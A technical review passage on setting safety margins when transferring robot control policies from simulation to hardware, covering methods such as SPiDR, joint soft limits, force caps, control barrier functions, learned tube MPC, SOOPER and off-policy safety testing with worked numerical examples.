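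As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks. Training in a single simulator and ordinary domain randomization both exceeded the cost limit in every task, while SPiDR met it in all six. In three of the tasks, they varied the ensemble size from 1 to 128 simulators. SPiDR met the limit in all three with eight or more simulators, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly. With only one simulator in the ensemble, the variance is zero and the method reduces to domain randomization. Training took under an hour on one graphics card.

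*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) also found SPiDR safe throughout a comparison on other simulated tasks, though it earned less reward than a method that keeps learning from real data. All of these tests measure average cost, which can stay within the limit even when a rare run far exceeds it.

### When all the simulators share a mistake

The spread among simulators shows how much the randomized parameters matter, not how wrong the simulators are. If they all leave out the same effect, their predictions can agree and still be wrong. The small example by As and colleagues mentioned earlier shows this. In every simulator, one command leads with probability $0.5 + \varepsilon$ to a state that brings both reward and cost from then on, but the real probability is $0.5 + 2\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a limit of 50.49, the best simulated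 policy meets the limit exactly in simulation but has a cost of 51.48 on the real system. Changing how often each simulator is drawn makes no difference.

They also tested SPiDR on the car in the more realistic simulator, which includes tyre forces that the training simulator leaves out. Domain randomization had not been safe there, even with a wider range of throttle settings. SPiDR was the only method that met the cost limit, and RAMU did much worse on this task than on the others. SPiDR also met the limit on a simulated quadruped that trained with fixed friction and then ran on floors with much less friction.

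The likely reason is that the spread was large in the same places as the missing effect. Throttle settings and tyre forces both matter most when the car accelerates hard. A penalty on the spread therefore discouraged the driving in which the simulator was most wrong, even though the penalty contained no information about tyres. As and colleagues compared the penalty with the actual difference in cost in all six simulated tasks, and on average the penalty was larger in each. In a humanoid walking task the excess was close to zero.

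The method offers no protection where the simulators agree with each other but are wrong about the real robot. For example, the wheeled robot's simulators might vary the friction but leave out a motor delay. A policy that brakes gently at 3 m/s² then gets the same prediction from every simulator, so its penalty is zero for any $\lambda$. If the real brakes respond 0.1 s late, the robot travels 15 cm further at 1.5 m/s and ends up too close to the wall.

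The term $k_2\varepsilon$ in the bound covers shared errors of this kind and does not depend on the state or the command. SPiDR leaves it out of the penalty and relies on a large $\lambda$ to compensate, which cannot work where $v$ is zero. A constant penalty at every step is equivalent to a constant margin on the limit, so the theory supports combining the variance penalty, for errors that the randomized parameters reveal, with a constant, for errors they do not reveal. Engineers would have to set the constant from measurements on the real robot. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_C$ of 10 per metre, a shared error of 1 mm per step would add about 1 to the margin, and an error of 1 cm would add about 10.

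## How are margins set on distances, forces and joint limits?

For a physical limit, engineers can measure how far the real robot departs from the simulation, in radians, newtons or metres, and tighten the limit by that amount, though they often use a round number instead. A margin on accumulated cost is hard to choose because the cost is in arbitrary units.

### Soft limits on joints

A robot's description file lists each joint's range of angles, top speed and maximum torque. Training code for legged robots usually lets developers set a soft limit at a fraction of the hardware value and penalise the policy for crossing it. In Isaac Lab, an open-source framework for training simulated robots, the joint-angle fraction shortens the range equally at both ends. If a joint can turn through 2 rad, a fraction of 0.9 leaves 1.8 rad, a margin of 0.1 rad (about 6°) at each end.

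The default fraction in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.assets.articulation.articulation_cfg* is 1.0, so there is no margin unless the developer sets one. LeggedGym-Ex, which builds on the training code legged_gym, has separate fractions for angle, speed and torque, and its *legged_robot_config.py* sets all three to 1.0 by default. Developers often replace the default with a round number, such as the 0.9 that advrhumanoids uses as an example in the documentation of its robot-control software, or the 75% that As and colleagues chose for the Go1.

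These fractions are rules of thumb. They give a joint with a wide range a larger margin than one with a narrow range, although the model error depends on speed, load and motor delay. At 5 rad/s, a joint moves 0.1 rad in one 20 ms control step, which is the whole margin in the example above. Engineers could instead measure how much further each joint moves on the robot than in simulation, and apply the conformal rank to those differences to set the margin.

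A soft limit is also weaker than a tightened constraint, because the policy may cross it whenever the extra reward outweighs the penalty. The angle penalty in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* is proportional to the distance past the soft limit. With a weight of 1, staying 0.05 rad past the limit reduces the reward by only 0.05 per second of simulated time, or about 0.001 per 20 ms step. The speed penalty works the same way but stops growing at 1 rad/s over the limit. The torque penalty compares the torque the controller commanded with the torque the simulated motor applied after clipping, so it is zero until the motor reaches its limit and therefore provides no margin. Developers who want a margin have to lower the simulated motor's limit or write their own penalty.

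*Booster Lab* (2026), a training pipeline for the Booster T1 humanoid, subtracts 20 from the reward when a joint is outside its angle limit, while perfect tracking of the commanded forward speed adds only 3. A large penalty weight does not always help, however. LeggedGym-Ex by default raises a negative total reward to zero, so once the total has fallen to zero, further violations do not lower it.

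*CaT* (2024) instead ends simulated episodes early, with a probability that grows with the size of the constraint violation. It set limits on foot contact force, joint torque, speed, acceleration and the rate at which commands change, then transferred the policy directly to a real Solo-12 quadruped. LeggedGym-Ex has since added a version for the Unitree Go2. With this method, developers don't have to balance a penalty against the reward for each limit, but they still choose the size of the margin.

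Soft limits can also act on the robot itself. Many policies output target angles, which a simple controller turns into torques proportional to the distance from the target. A target beyond the joint's hard stop therefore presses the joint against the stop. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), on legged robots, moves such targets back once the joint enters a band just inside the stop:

$$\hat q_{\text{new}} = \hat q - \frac{q - q^{\text{soft}}}{q^{\text{hard}} - q^{\text{soft}}}\,\big(\hat q - q^{\text{hard}}\big)$$

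Here $q$ is the joint's current angle and $\hat q$ its target. Suppose the band runs from 1.9 to 2.0 rad and the policy outputs a target of 2.4 rad. At 1.95 rad the target becomes 2.2 rad, and at 2.0 rad it becomes 2.0 rad, so the controller no longer pushes towards the stop. Targets that move the joint away from the stop stay unchanged. The same rule runs in simulation, so the policy learns with it and the rule does not add to the sim-to-real gap.

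The band only removes the push, and a moving joint still needs room to slow down. Stopping from 5 rad/s within 0.1 rad takes a deceleration of 125 rad/s². The band's width should therefore be based on the joint's top speed and available braking torque, much like the robot's stopping distance at the wall.

*Booster Lab* sets its torque and speed limits from measurements. An electric motor delivers roughly constant torque up to a certain speed, above which the available torque falls. The researchers measured this curve for the T1's actuators and used the torque and speed at its knee, the point where it bends, as the limits in simulation. These limits form a rectangle under the measured curve, so the simulated motor never delivers torque that the real one couldn't, but the policy also cannot use the higher speeds available at lower torque. The knee moves to lower speeds as the battery runs down,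 so limits measured on a full battery leave no margin for a partly drained one.

### Force caps during contact

Contact forces are hard to predict because small position errors can cause large force errors. If a part behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, moving a gripper a distance $x$ too far presses on it with a force $kx$. If an object of mass $m$ lands on such a surface at speed $v$, the peak force is $v\sqrt{km}$. If the real surface is four times as stiff as the simulated one, the same squeeze produces four times the force and the same impact produces twice the force. To keep the force on the real robot below 30 N, the simulated cap would have to be 7.5 N for squeezing and 15 N for impacts. A force margin therefore works better as a ratio than as a fixed number of newtons.

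Kataoka, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Manual Block Assembly via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, chose their force caps by testing on the robot. Two xArm6 arms had to join three magnetic blocks into a U shape. Pressing a block into the floor could overload the joints and shut an arm down, and strong forces could break a block even when the arms were within their own limits. In simulation, the researchers penalised the policy whenever a contact force exceeded its cap, which was lower for blocks pressed against the floor than for other contacts.

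Policies trained with a floor-contact cap of 3.0 or higher often caused electric current faults on the real arms, so the researchers chose 2.5. For all other contacts, a cap of 5.0 was low enough. These caps are in the simulator's own units, so they can't be compared directly with the arms' load limits. The researchers based them on whether faults occurred, not on measured forces, and the evidence doesn't show how far 2.5 is from the point where faults begin.

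Lower caps made the task harder to learn. The table shows how many simulated steps training took to reach 90% success in simulation. "Failed" means less than 10% success after 3 billion steps.

| Force cap (simulator units) | Steps with this floor cap (millions) | Steps with this cap on all contacts (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 840 | 840 |
| 4.0 | not tested | 2,600 |
| 3.75 | 1,030 | not tested |
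| 3.0 | not tested | failed |
| 2.5 | 1,220 | not tested |
| 2.0 | not tested | failed |
| 1.5 | 1,420 | not tested |
| 1.0 | failed | failed |

Training took 45% more steps with a floor cap of 2.5 than with one of 5.0, or about three more hours on the researchers' 4,000 processors. Lowering the general cap, which covers every contact, by a fifth tripled the training time, and at 3.0 the policy did not learn the task. The arms need some force to grip the blocks and pull magnets apart, so lowering the general cap soon makes the task impossible. The researchers ran each setting at most twice and kept the better run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

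On the real arms, the final policy assembled the blocks in 50% of 20 trials. Policies trained without sensor noise, or without reproducing the arms' delay and smoothing of commands, succeeded in 10% or less. Loose force caps caused faults on the hardware, but the experiment did not measure how much the stricter caps raised the success rate.

The 2026 gripper case limited a distance in order to limit a force. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* trained two UR5e arms to lift an industrial part together. In simulation, squeezing or pulling too hard only makes the part slip, so the simulator gives the policy little reason to avoid it, although the same action could break the real part. The researchers therefore ended an episode whenever the distance between the grippers differed by more than $\delta$ from its value when they first gripped the part:

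$$|d_t - d_0| > \delta$$

The 2 cm limit was unsafe on the hardware because the simulator left out a coupler, a connecting piece in the gripper assembly. The researchers considered this structural difference too small to justify training a new policy from scratch. Training under the stricter limits took 200,000 further steps, compared with up to 1.8 million in the original training, which ran for 9,000 episodes of at most 200 steps.

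The coupler could matter because the policy commands joint speeds, so a longer gripper moves further for the same rotation. A coupler of length $c$ adds about $c\,\Delta\varphi$ to the tip's movement when the wrist turns by $\Delta\varphi$. If the coupler were 1.5 cm long and each wrist turned 0.35 rad (20°), each tip would move about 5 mm further, and the distance between the grippers could be off by about 1 cm. The paper reports neither the coupler length nor any force measured on the hardware, so 1.5 cm and 1 cm remain rules of thumb.

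Both arms lifted the part in about 24 seconds without squeezing or tearing it. The real system also smoothed the commands and rejected any that changed too abruptly, so the stricter distance limit may not be the only reason the lift succeeded.

### Obstacles and people

Path planners for mobile robots usually treat the robot as a point and enlarge every obstacle by the robot's radius. To add a margin, engineers enlarge the obstacles further by the largest tracking error $e$, which in tube-based MPC is the width of the tube in position.

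Other errors need their own allowance. For a robot with a radius of 0.15 m, a tracking error of 0.10 m and an obstacle position known to within 0.05 m, the planner must enlarge each obstacle by 0.30 m. It will then send this robot, which is 0.30 m wide, only through gaps of at least 0.60 m. Some planners also check a path only at intervals. With checks every 0.2 m, a straight path can cut 1.5 cm into the enlarged circle around a pillar 10 cm thick without any check detecting it. The enlargement is based on measurement only if the error $e$ was measured, and a planner will also run with a guessed value.

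For industrial robots near people, ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, adds up a margin of this kind term by term. ISO 10218:2025, the revised safety standard for industrial robots, has absorbed its requirements into Part 2. The protective separation distance is

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and $S_s$ is its stopping distance. $C$ is how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. For example, if a robot moving at 1 m/s reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes to a stop in 0.3 s over 0.15 m, a person walking at the standard speed of 1.6 m/s covers 0.64 m before it stops. With 0.10 m for $C$, 0.05 m for $Z_d$ and 0.01 m for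 $Z_r$, the total is 1.05 m. The stopping distance and the uncertainties come from measurement, but the walking speed, which accounts for most of the total, is a convention, and someone running towards the robot exceeds it.

### Barrier functions and a shrunken safe set

A safety filter can enforce a distance while the robot runs, whatever planner or policy issues the commands. It changes a command only as much as needed to keep the robot in its safe set. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the robot at the wall, $h$ is the distance to the wall minus 0.5 m. The filter requires

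$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a constant chosen by the engineer. When the robot drives straight at the wall, $\dot h$ is minus its speed, so the filter caps the speed at $\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the cap is 2 m/s at 1 m from the limit and 0.2 m/s at 10 cm. If the robot followed its commands perfectly, it would slow down smoothly and never cross the limit.

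Now suppose the actual speed can differ from the commanded one by up to $\delta$. The filter then guarantees only that

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h - \delta$$

and $h$ can fall until the right-hand side is zero, at $h = -\delta/\alpha$. At that point the filter commands the robot to back away at speed $\delta$, which the worst error exactly cancels. With $\delta = 0.1$ m/s and $\alpha = 2$ per second, the robot can overstep the limit by 5 cm. The remedy is to shrink the safe set by that amount and use $h - 0.05$ in the filter in place of $h$. The speed cap becomes $2h - 0.1$, so this margin is the same as driving 0.1 m/s slower at every distance.

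A larger $\alpha$ reduces the margin but makes the robot brake harder. A robot that follows the cap slows down at a rate of $\alpha$ times its speed, or 3 m/s² at 1.5 m/s with $\alpha = 2$. The slipperiest floor in the earlier example allows 3.9 m/s², so at this speed $\alpha$ can be at most 2.6 per second and the margin must be at least 3.8 cm. With a larger $\alpha$ the wheels slide and the speed error can be much larger than the 0.1 m/s assumed, so $\delta$ has to come from measurements at the braking rates the filter will command.

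Shrinking the safe set requires a value for $\delta$ in advance. Input-to-state safety is a weaker property, which allows the robot to overstep its limit by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance and vanishes without one. To obtain it, engineers add a term to the filter's condition for the nominal model:

$$\dot h_{\text{nominal}} \ge -\alpha h + \frac{b^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $b$ is how much a unit of command error changes $\dot h$, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant the engineer chooses. An error of up to $\delta$ can lower $\dot h$ by at most $b\delta$, and $b^2/\varepsilon - b\delta$ is never less than $-\varepsilon\delta^2/4$, whatever the value of $b$. Therefore

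$$h \ge -\frac{\varepsilon\,\delta^2}{4\alpha}$$

For the robot at the wall, $b = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 20$, the speed cap falls by 0.05 m/s and the possible overstep is 2.5 cm, half of what it was. The filter doesn't contain $\delta$, so the engineer can compute the overstep for any error found later. The added term is small when command errors barely affect the distance, for example when the robot drives almost parallel to the wall.

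However, a constant $\varepsilon$ makes the filter as cautious far from the limit as close to it. Suppose a truck must stay at least 1.5 s behind the vehicle ahead, and let $h$ be the gap minus 1.5 s times the truck's speed. If the truck's acceleration can be off by 0.5 m/s², $\dot h$ can be off by 0.75 m/s, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ per second the gap can end up 1.5 m too short. Setting $\varepsilon = 3$ prevents this because $b = 1.5$, so $b^2/\varepsilon = 0.75$ offsets the largest error in $\dot h$. But the truck then follows 1.5 m further back than required even when its acceleration is exact.

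The tunable version lets $\varepsilon$ grow with $h$. With $\varepsilon = 3e^{h}$, where $h$ is in metres, the filter is as strict at the limit as before, so the truck still cannot cross it. The added term shrinks further from the limit, so at constant speed the truck follows only 0.73 m further back than required, about half the previous extra gap. The bound on the error stays fixed as the robot runs.

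In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested input-to-state safety on a real heavy truck without a trailer. The truck's engine and brakes did not deliver exactly the commanded acceleration, which undermined the safety guarantee of an ordinary barrier filter. The researchers measured these disturbances, designed a robust filter to account for them, and reported that it kept the truck safe without reducing performance.

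## Can the margin vary with the motion or shrink as real data arrive?

A margin that covers the worst case is too large most of the time. If the wheeled robot at the wall always used the 0.38 m that it needs at 3 m/s, it would plan to stop 0.88 m from the wall however slowly it drove. The planner could instead use

$$h(x) \ge 0.5 + 0.042\,v^2$$

where $v$ is the speed in m/s at which the robot starts to brake. The robot could then drive fast in the open and still get close to the wall by slowing down first.

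For most robots nobody has such a formula, so engineers have to learn from recorded runs how the error depends on the motion. A margin chosen before the robot has run must also allow for what engineers don't yet know about the robot, and data from its runs can reduce that allowance.

### A tube that depends on the plan

In *Dynamic Tube MPC*, Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024) learned how the tracking error of ARCHER, a hopping robot that balances with three flywheels, depends on the plan. Their planner treats the robot as a point on the floor that moves at a commanded velocity of up to 0.2 m/s in each direction. A tracking controller makes the robot lean so that it follows the point. The error $e$ is the horizontal distance between the point and the robot, and the tube is a circle of radius $w$ around the point.

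The researchers simulated 8,192 hoppers at a time and recorded 409,600 runs of 20 seconds each under random commands, about 95 days of hopping. They then trained a neural network to predict the tube radius at each step of a plan from the planned positions and velocities and the robot's recent errors. The training loss for one step is

$$\begin{cases} 0.9\,(e - w) & \text{if } w < e \\ 0.1\,(w - e) & \text{if } w \ge e \end{cases}$$

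so a tube that is too narrow costs nine times as much as one that is too wide by the same amount. Widening the tube slightly reduces the loss as long as more than 10% of errors lie outside it, and raises the loss once fewer do. The best tube therefore contains the error 90% of the time. (The paper's formula has the two weights the wrong way round, which would give a 10% tube, but on held-out simulated runs the tubes contained the error at least 90% of the time.) Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou had already trained tubes with this loss in *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC* (2020). Compton and colleagues added far more data, the error history and a real robot.

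The tube's width should depend on past errors as well as the current one, because a hopper that is 5 cm off its path and drifting away needs a wider tube than one that is 5 cm off and on its way back. Adding past errors as inputs made the predicted tubes fit the real errors more closely, with little further improvement beyond a history of about 25 steps, or 2.5 seconds.

The planner includes the network as a constraint. If obstacle $i$ is a circle with centre $c_i$ and radius $r_i$, already enlarged by the robot's own radius, the planned position $z_j$ at step $j$ must satisfy

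$$\|z_j - c_i\| \ge r_i + w_j$$

Because $w_j$ depends on the planned velocities, the optimiser can make the tube narrower by planning a slower approach.

The researchers compared this planner with fixed tubes in simulation, on a route through a narrow gap. A fixed tube that contained 90% of the errors at speeds of up to 0.2 m/s was too wide for the gap, so the robot could not reach the goal. With the speed limit lowered to 0.04 m/s everywhere, a fixed tube fitted through the gap, and the robot took about 40 seconds. With the learned tube it took about 20 seconds, because it slowed down only between the obstacles. The comparison did not include a simpler alternative, such as a lower speed limit near obstacles with a separate fixed tube for each speed, so it doesn't show how much of the gain requires a neural network.

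On the real ARCHER, the planner ran ten times a second. To keep up, it stopped each optimisation after four iterations, so a plan may not meet the tube constraint exactly. In both hardware trials that the paper shows, the robot moved fast in the open and slowed down between obstacles, in one case almost to a standstill. The researchers argue that classic tube MPC could not have done this without a very low speed limit. They do not report how often the real robot left its tube, which would have been the most direct test of the margin.

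With a tube set at the 90% quantile, the robot would be outside it for about 20 steps of a 200-step run on average, and beside an obstacle there is no margin beyond the tube. Tube MPC's proof that a plan always exists also does not apply, because it requires a disturbance bound that is never exceeded. Engineers could train the network for a higher quantile, but its predictions would then depend on rarer errors, and the tubes would be wider.

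The quantile is also computed from simulated hoppers. The researchers randomized stiffness, damping and other parameters, including the centre of mass, which they varied by up to 5 mm because ARCHER's tracking is extremely sensitive to it. This widened the tubes and helped the transfer to the real robot, but they did not add an allowance for effects missing from all the simulations. To account for these, one could run the real robot along a few dozen plans, record how far each error exceeds the predicted radius, and add a conformal quantile of these excesses to the tube radius.

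Compton and colleagues name the mismatch between training and use as the method's main limitation. The training runs used random commands, while the robot follows plans from an optimiser. The researchers shaped the random commands to resemble such plans, and suggest collecting the training data with a planner instead. The problem may be worse than an ordinary mismatch, because the optimiser looks for fast plans with narrow tubes and so will favour plans for which the network's prediction is too small. The same bias leads a training program to exploit errors in its simulator.

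### Learning the disturbance set on the robot

The hopper's tube changes with the plan, but the network that produces it does not change as the robot runs. With a linear model, a robot that measures its full state can collect new evidence about the disturbance at every step, because the disturbance is the part of the movement that the model did not predict.

*Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* uses these values to replace a disturbance set that engineers have deliberately chosen too large. The method starts from this conservative set $\mathcal{W}$ and a collection of recorded disturbances, and looks for the smallest scaled and shifted copy of $\mathcal{W}$ that contains all of them:

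$$\hat{\mathcal{W}} = (1-\alpha)\,v \oplus \alpha\,\mathcal{W}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1, \; v \in \mathcal{W}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the copy and $v$ its position. Every choice of these values keeps the copy inside $\mathcal{W}$, so the learned margin is never larger than the conservative one. Finding the best copy is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly.

In the corridor example, $\mathcal{W}$ runs from −0.02 to 0.02 m per step, and the tracking controller removes a fifth of the error at each step. Suppose all recorded disturbances lie between −0.004 and 0.010 m. The copy of $\mathcal{W}$ that contains them is then 35% as wide as $\mathcal{W}$ and shifted by 0.003 m. The tube also shrinks to 35% of its width and shifts by 0.003/0.2 = 0.015 m, so there is no need to recompute it from an infinite sum of sets. The robot needs 0.05 m of margin from one wall and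 0.02 m from the other, instead of 0.10 m from both.

The price is that the guarantee becomes probabilistic, because a future disturbance can fall outside the learned set. For independent disturbances, the chance of this at any one step is at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\gamma$, if the number of recorded disturbances is at least

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\gamma} + n_x\right)$$

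Here $e \approx 2.718$ and $n_x$ is the number of state variables. With two state variables, a 5% chance and 95% confidence, this gives 159 samples.

When a disturbance falls outside the learned set, the method enlarges the set just enough to include it. The margin therefore shrinks once, when the learned set replaces the conservative one, and can only grow after that. If it grows while the robot is close to a limit, the stricter problem may have no solution. In 300 simulated runs of one car following another, started close to the edge of the feasible region, the controller kept a feasible plan in 84% of runs when it began with 10 recorded disturbances and in all runs when it began with 100 or more.

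The upper limit on the risk that the paper reports with these results is about a quarter lower than the theorem gives, because the paper puts the term $n_x$ inside the logarithm instead of outside it. For 100 samples, the limit should be 11.5% instead of 8.4%. The simulated disturbances were also independent from step to step. In car-following, they include the acceleration of the car in front, and a real driver brakes for seconds at a time, so a hundred consecutive measurements may contain no hard braking.

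A single scaling factor leaves too much margin when the conservative set is too large in one direction and about right in another. If position errors reach only 20% of their assumed maximum but speed errors reach 90%, uniform scaling has to keep about 90% of both. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives each face of the disturbance set its own factor, so the position bound can shrink independently of the speed bound. The extra factors require more data. For a rectangular set with two state variables and four faces, the theorem requires 285 samples at the same 5% and 95% levels, compared with 159 for uniform scaling.

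Their planner also chooses the size of the tube at each step, as long as it leaves room for the next disturbance. In the corridor, with a bound of 0.010 m learned from data, the margins over the first three steps can be as small as 0.010, 0.018 and 0.024 m, about half the conservative values. The tube returns to its full conservative size from the end of the planning horizon onwards, so the plan must still end somewhere that is safe under the original assumption.

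Conformal prediction can also update a margin while the robot runs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety filter of this kind to policies in simulated benchmark tasks with changing physical parameters. The filter draws several candidate commands from the policy, predicts the next state for each with a model fitted to recent transitions, and discards those whose predicted state is closer to danger than the margin. The margin is a conformal quantile of the model's past errors. If the floor becomes slippery, the past errors are no longer exchangeable with the next one and the usual guarantee fails. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction widen the margin after each miss, when the error exceeds the margin, and narrow it slightly after each success. This keeps the long-run share of misses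 near the target, but the margin is still too small for the first few steps on the slippery floor because it widens only after misses.

### A bound that falls with the number of real samples

Limits on accumulated cost are harder to adapt in this way, because a single step gives little information about the expected total of a whole run. One approach uses real data to identify which simulated robots the real one resembles. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, a neural network called an encoder summarises recorded transitions in a short vector $\hat z$ that describes the robot and its surroundings. The policy receives this vector as an extra input, so it can brake earlier on a floor that appears slippery.

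After $N$ real transitions, the estimate $\hat z$ still differs from the correct description $z^\star$ by an average distance $\epsilon(N)$. If the expected cost changes by at most $L_c$ per unit of this distance, then

$$C_{\text{real}} \;\le\; d + L_c\,\epsilon(N)$$

where $d$ is the cost limit used in training. The second term is the margin that the robot still needs, and it falls as data arrive. The paper assumes that $\epsilon(N)$ goes to zero without giving a rate. If it fell like $1/\sqrt{N}$, as the error of an average does, a margin of 2 after 100 transitions would become 0.2 after 10,000. At 50 steps per second, that is the difference between 2 seconds and a little over 3 minutes of driving.

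The margin comes from the method's cautious estimate of future cost, which averages the predicted outcomes after dropping the lowest fraction $\eta$. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the ordinary average, and a higher $\eta$ is more cautious. The researchers use simulation to calibrate how quickly $\epsilon(N)$ falls and how much cost each value of $\eta$ saves. The robot starts with a high $\eta$ and lowers it as $N$ grows.

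The researchers tested the method only in simulation, in new environments that included some outside the training range. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the average cost was 8.9, compared with 11.2 for SPiDR and 35.9 for ordinary domain randomization. The reward was 49.6, compared with 43.4 for SPiDR and 83.2 for domain randomization, which got its higher reward by exceeding the limit. In a driving task with a limit of 20, the cost was 16.8 for the method, 18.5 for SPiDR and 21.6 for domain randomization. When the researchers switched off the cautious start in the navigation task, the cost began above the limit and fell only as the estimate improved.

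The bound depends on strong assumptions. The real robot must lie within the range of the randomized simulators, so the term $L_c\epsilon(N)$ covers the risk of confusing one simulated robot with another but not an effect that all simulators leave out. The proof also assumes that the trained policy meets the limit in every simulated environment when it knows $z^\star$, although training enforces the limit only on average. The paper proves that a safe $\eta$ exists once $N$ exceeds some minimum, so the robot has to collect its first batch of data before the proof applies, relying on the calibration from simulation.

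### A safe policy to fall back on

A robot can collect those first data more safely if it already has a cautious policy that is known to be safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called SOOPER. The robot learns a new policy on the real system and switches to the safe one whenever continuing could use up its cost budget.

At every step $t$, the robot adds up the discounted cost so far, $c_{<t}$, and estimates the cost of carrying out the new policy's next command $a_t$ and then following the safe policy for the rest of the run. It uses the new policy's command only if

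$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t, a_t) < d$$

and otherwise the safe policy's command. Suppose the budget $d$ is 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot has accumulated a cost of 4 after 100 steps, when later costs count for 37% of their value. If the estimate $Q_n$ is 12, the total is 8.4 and the new policy continues. If it is 18, the total is 10.6 and the safe policy takes over. Since the robot checks before it acts, it always has a way to finish the run within the budget, provided $Q_n$ is not too low.

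The margin is in $Q_n$, which is deliberately too high. Wendl and colleagues learn a model of the real system from recorded transitions and simulate the safe policy in it with an added penalty at every step:

$$c(s,a) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty after $n$ episodes, measured as the disagreement among several neural networks. The penalty resembles the one in SPiDR, but the disagreement among SPiDR's simulators stays the same however long the robot operates. These networks learn from real transitions, so their disagreement shrinks where the robot has been, and the penalty shrinks with it. The safe policy then takes over later and less often.

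The new policy trains on runs simulated with the learned model, and each run ends when the switch would occur. At that point the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the safe policy would have earned from there on, so it learns to avoid the switch only if it can do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, which leads the robot to gather data in places it cannot yet use fully because the margin there is large.

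With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and the average loss of reward compared with the best safe policy tends to zero. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics, and a known limit $B$ on how complicated the true dynamics are, which is the same quantity that makes Gaussian-process intervals hard to justify. For a robot with six state variables, a noise level of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theoretical formula gives a penalty $\lambda$ of at least about 6,800 if the confidence factor $\beta$ is 1 or more. With $\lambda$ at 6,800, a model uncertainty of 0.001 adds 6.8 to the cost of every step, when the largest ordinary cost is 1, so the robot would never leave its safe policy. The experiments instead estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between neural networks, and the guarantee holds only if that disagreement bounds the model's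 error.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the safe policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. It was the only method of the four that met the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks. Two of the other three were standard CMDP solvers, which have no safety guarantee while they are still learning. In each task, SOOPER earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed safe.

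They also trained it directly on a remote-controlled race car, in a task like the one in the SPiDR trials, with a safe policy from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, the car eventually earned about twice the safe policy's reward, while the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. This is stronger evidence than most of the methods in this section have, but it comes from one car and one task.

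SOOPER still needs a margin sized beforehand. Its safe fallback policy must meet the cost limit for every dynamics model that is plausible before any real data exist, so someone has to decide how wrong the simulator might be. Wendl and colleagues mention SPiDR and RAMU among the ways to train such a policy. An oversized initial margin makes the robot slow at first, though learning can recover some of the lost performance. If the initial margin is too small, the fallback policy itself is unsafe.

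### Testing a new policy on the old one's data

Many robots already run a safe policy that engineers want to replace with a better one trained in simulation, but testing the new policy on the robot could be unsafe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* proposes Dejavu, a method that estimates the new policy's real-world cost from runs of the old one.

Both policies must choose their commands with some randomness. If the new policy gives a command a probability of 0.3 in a situation where the old one gives it 0.2, every run in which the old policy chose that command counts 1.5 times. Multiplying these ratios along a run gives a weight $\rho_{0:t}$ for each step, and the weighted cost has the right average:

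$$C_{\text{real}}(\text{new}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \rho_{0:t}\, c_t\right]$$

The expectation is over runs of the old policy on the real system. The formula doesn't use a simulator, so an inaccurate simulator cannot make the estimate wrong.

A finite number of runs gives only an approximate average, so Dejavu computes an upper bound $U_n$ on it from $n$ runs. For this it uses a betting argument. For each possible value of the true average, imagine a gambler who bets that the average is lower. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's capital ever grows by a factor of $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The method therefore rules out every value at which the capital has grown that much. The resulting bound holds for all $n$ at once, so engineers can check it after every new batch of runs and stop as soon as the new policy passes. The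 new policy goes into service if

$$U_n + \frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \le d$$

where the second term allows for costs after the end of a run of $H$ steps. With runs of 500 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest cost of 1, it is 0.66.

Because the test determines whether the policy is safe, the cost limit in the simulator can be above or below $d$, and the margin now affects how much real data the test needs. Suppose the real limit is 25, the simulator underestimates the cost by 4, and the weighted costs of individual runs have a standard deviation of 15. A policy trained to a simulated limit of 16 has a real cost of 20, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval would need about 24 runs to show that this is below 25. With a simulated limit of 20, the real cost is 24 and the same interval needs about 610 runs. (A bound that is valid at every stopping time needs more runs in both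 cases, as does the allowance for long runs.) At a simulated limit of 21 or more, the real cost is at least 25 and the policy should fail the test. A smaller margin in simulation can therefore give a faster policy, but the policy takes longer to approve, and if the margin is too small, the policy fails the test and the training is wasted.

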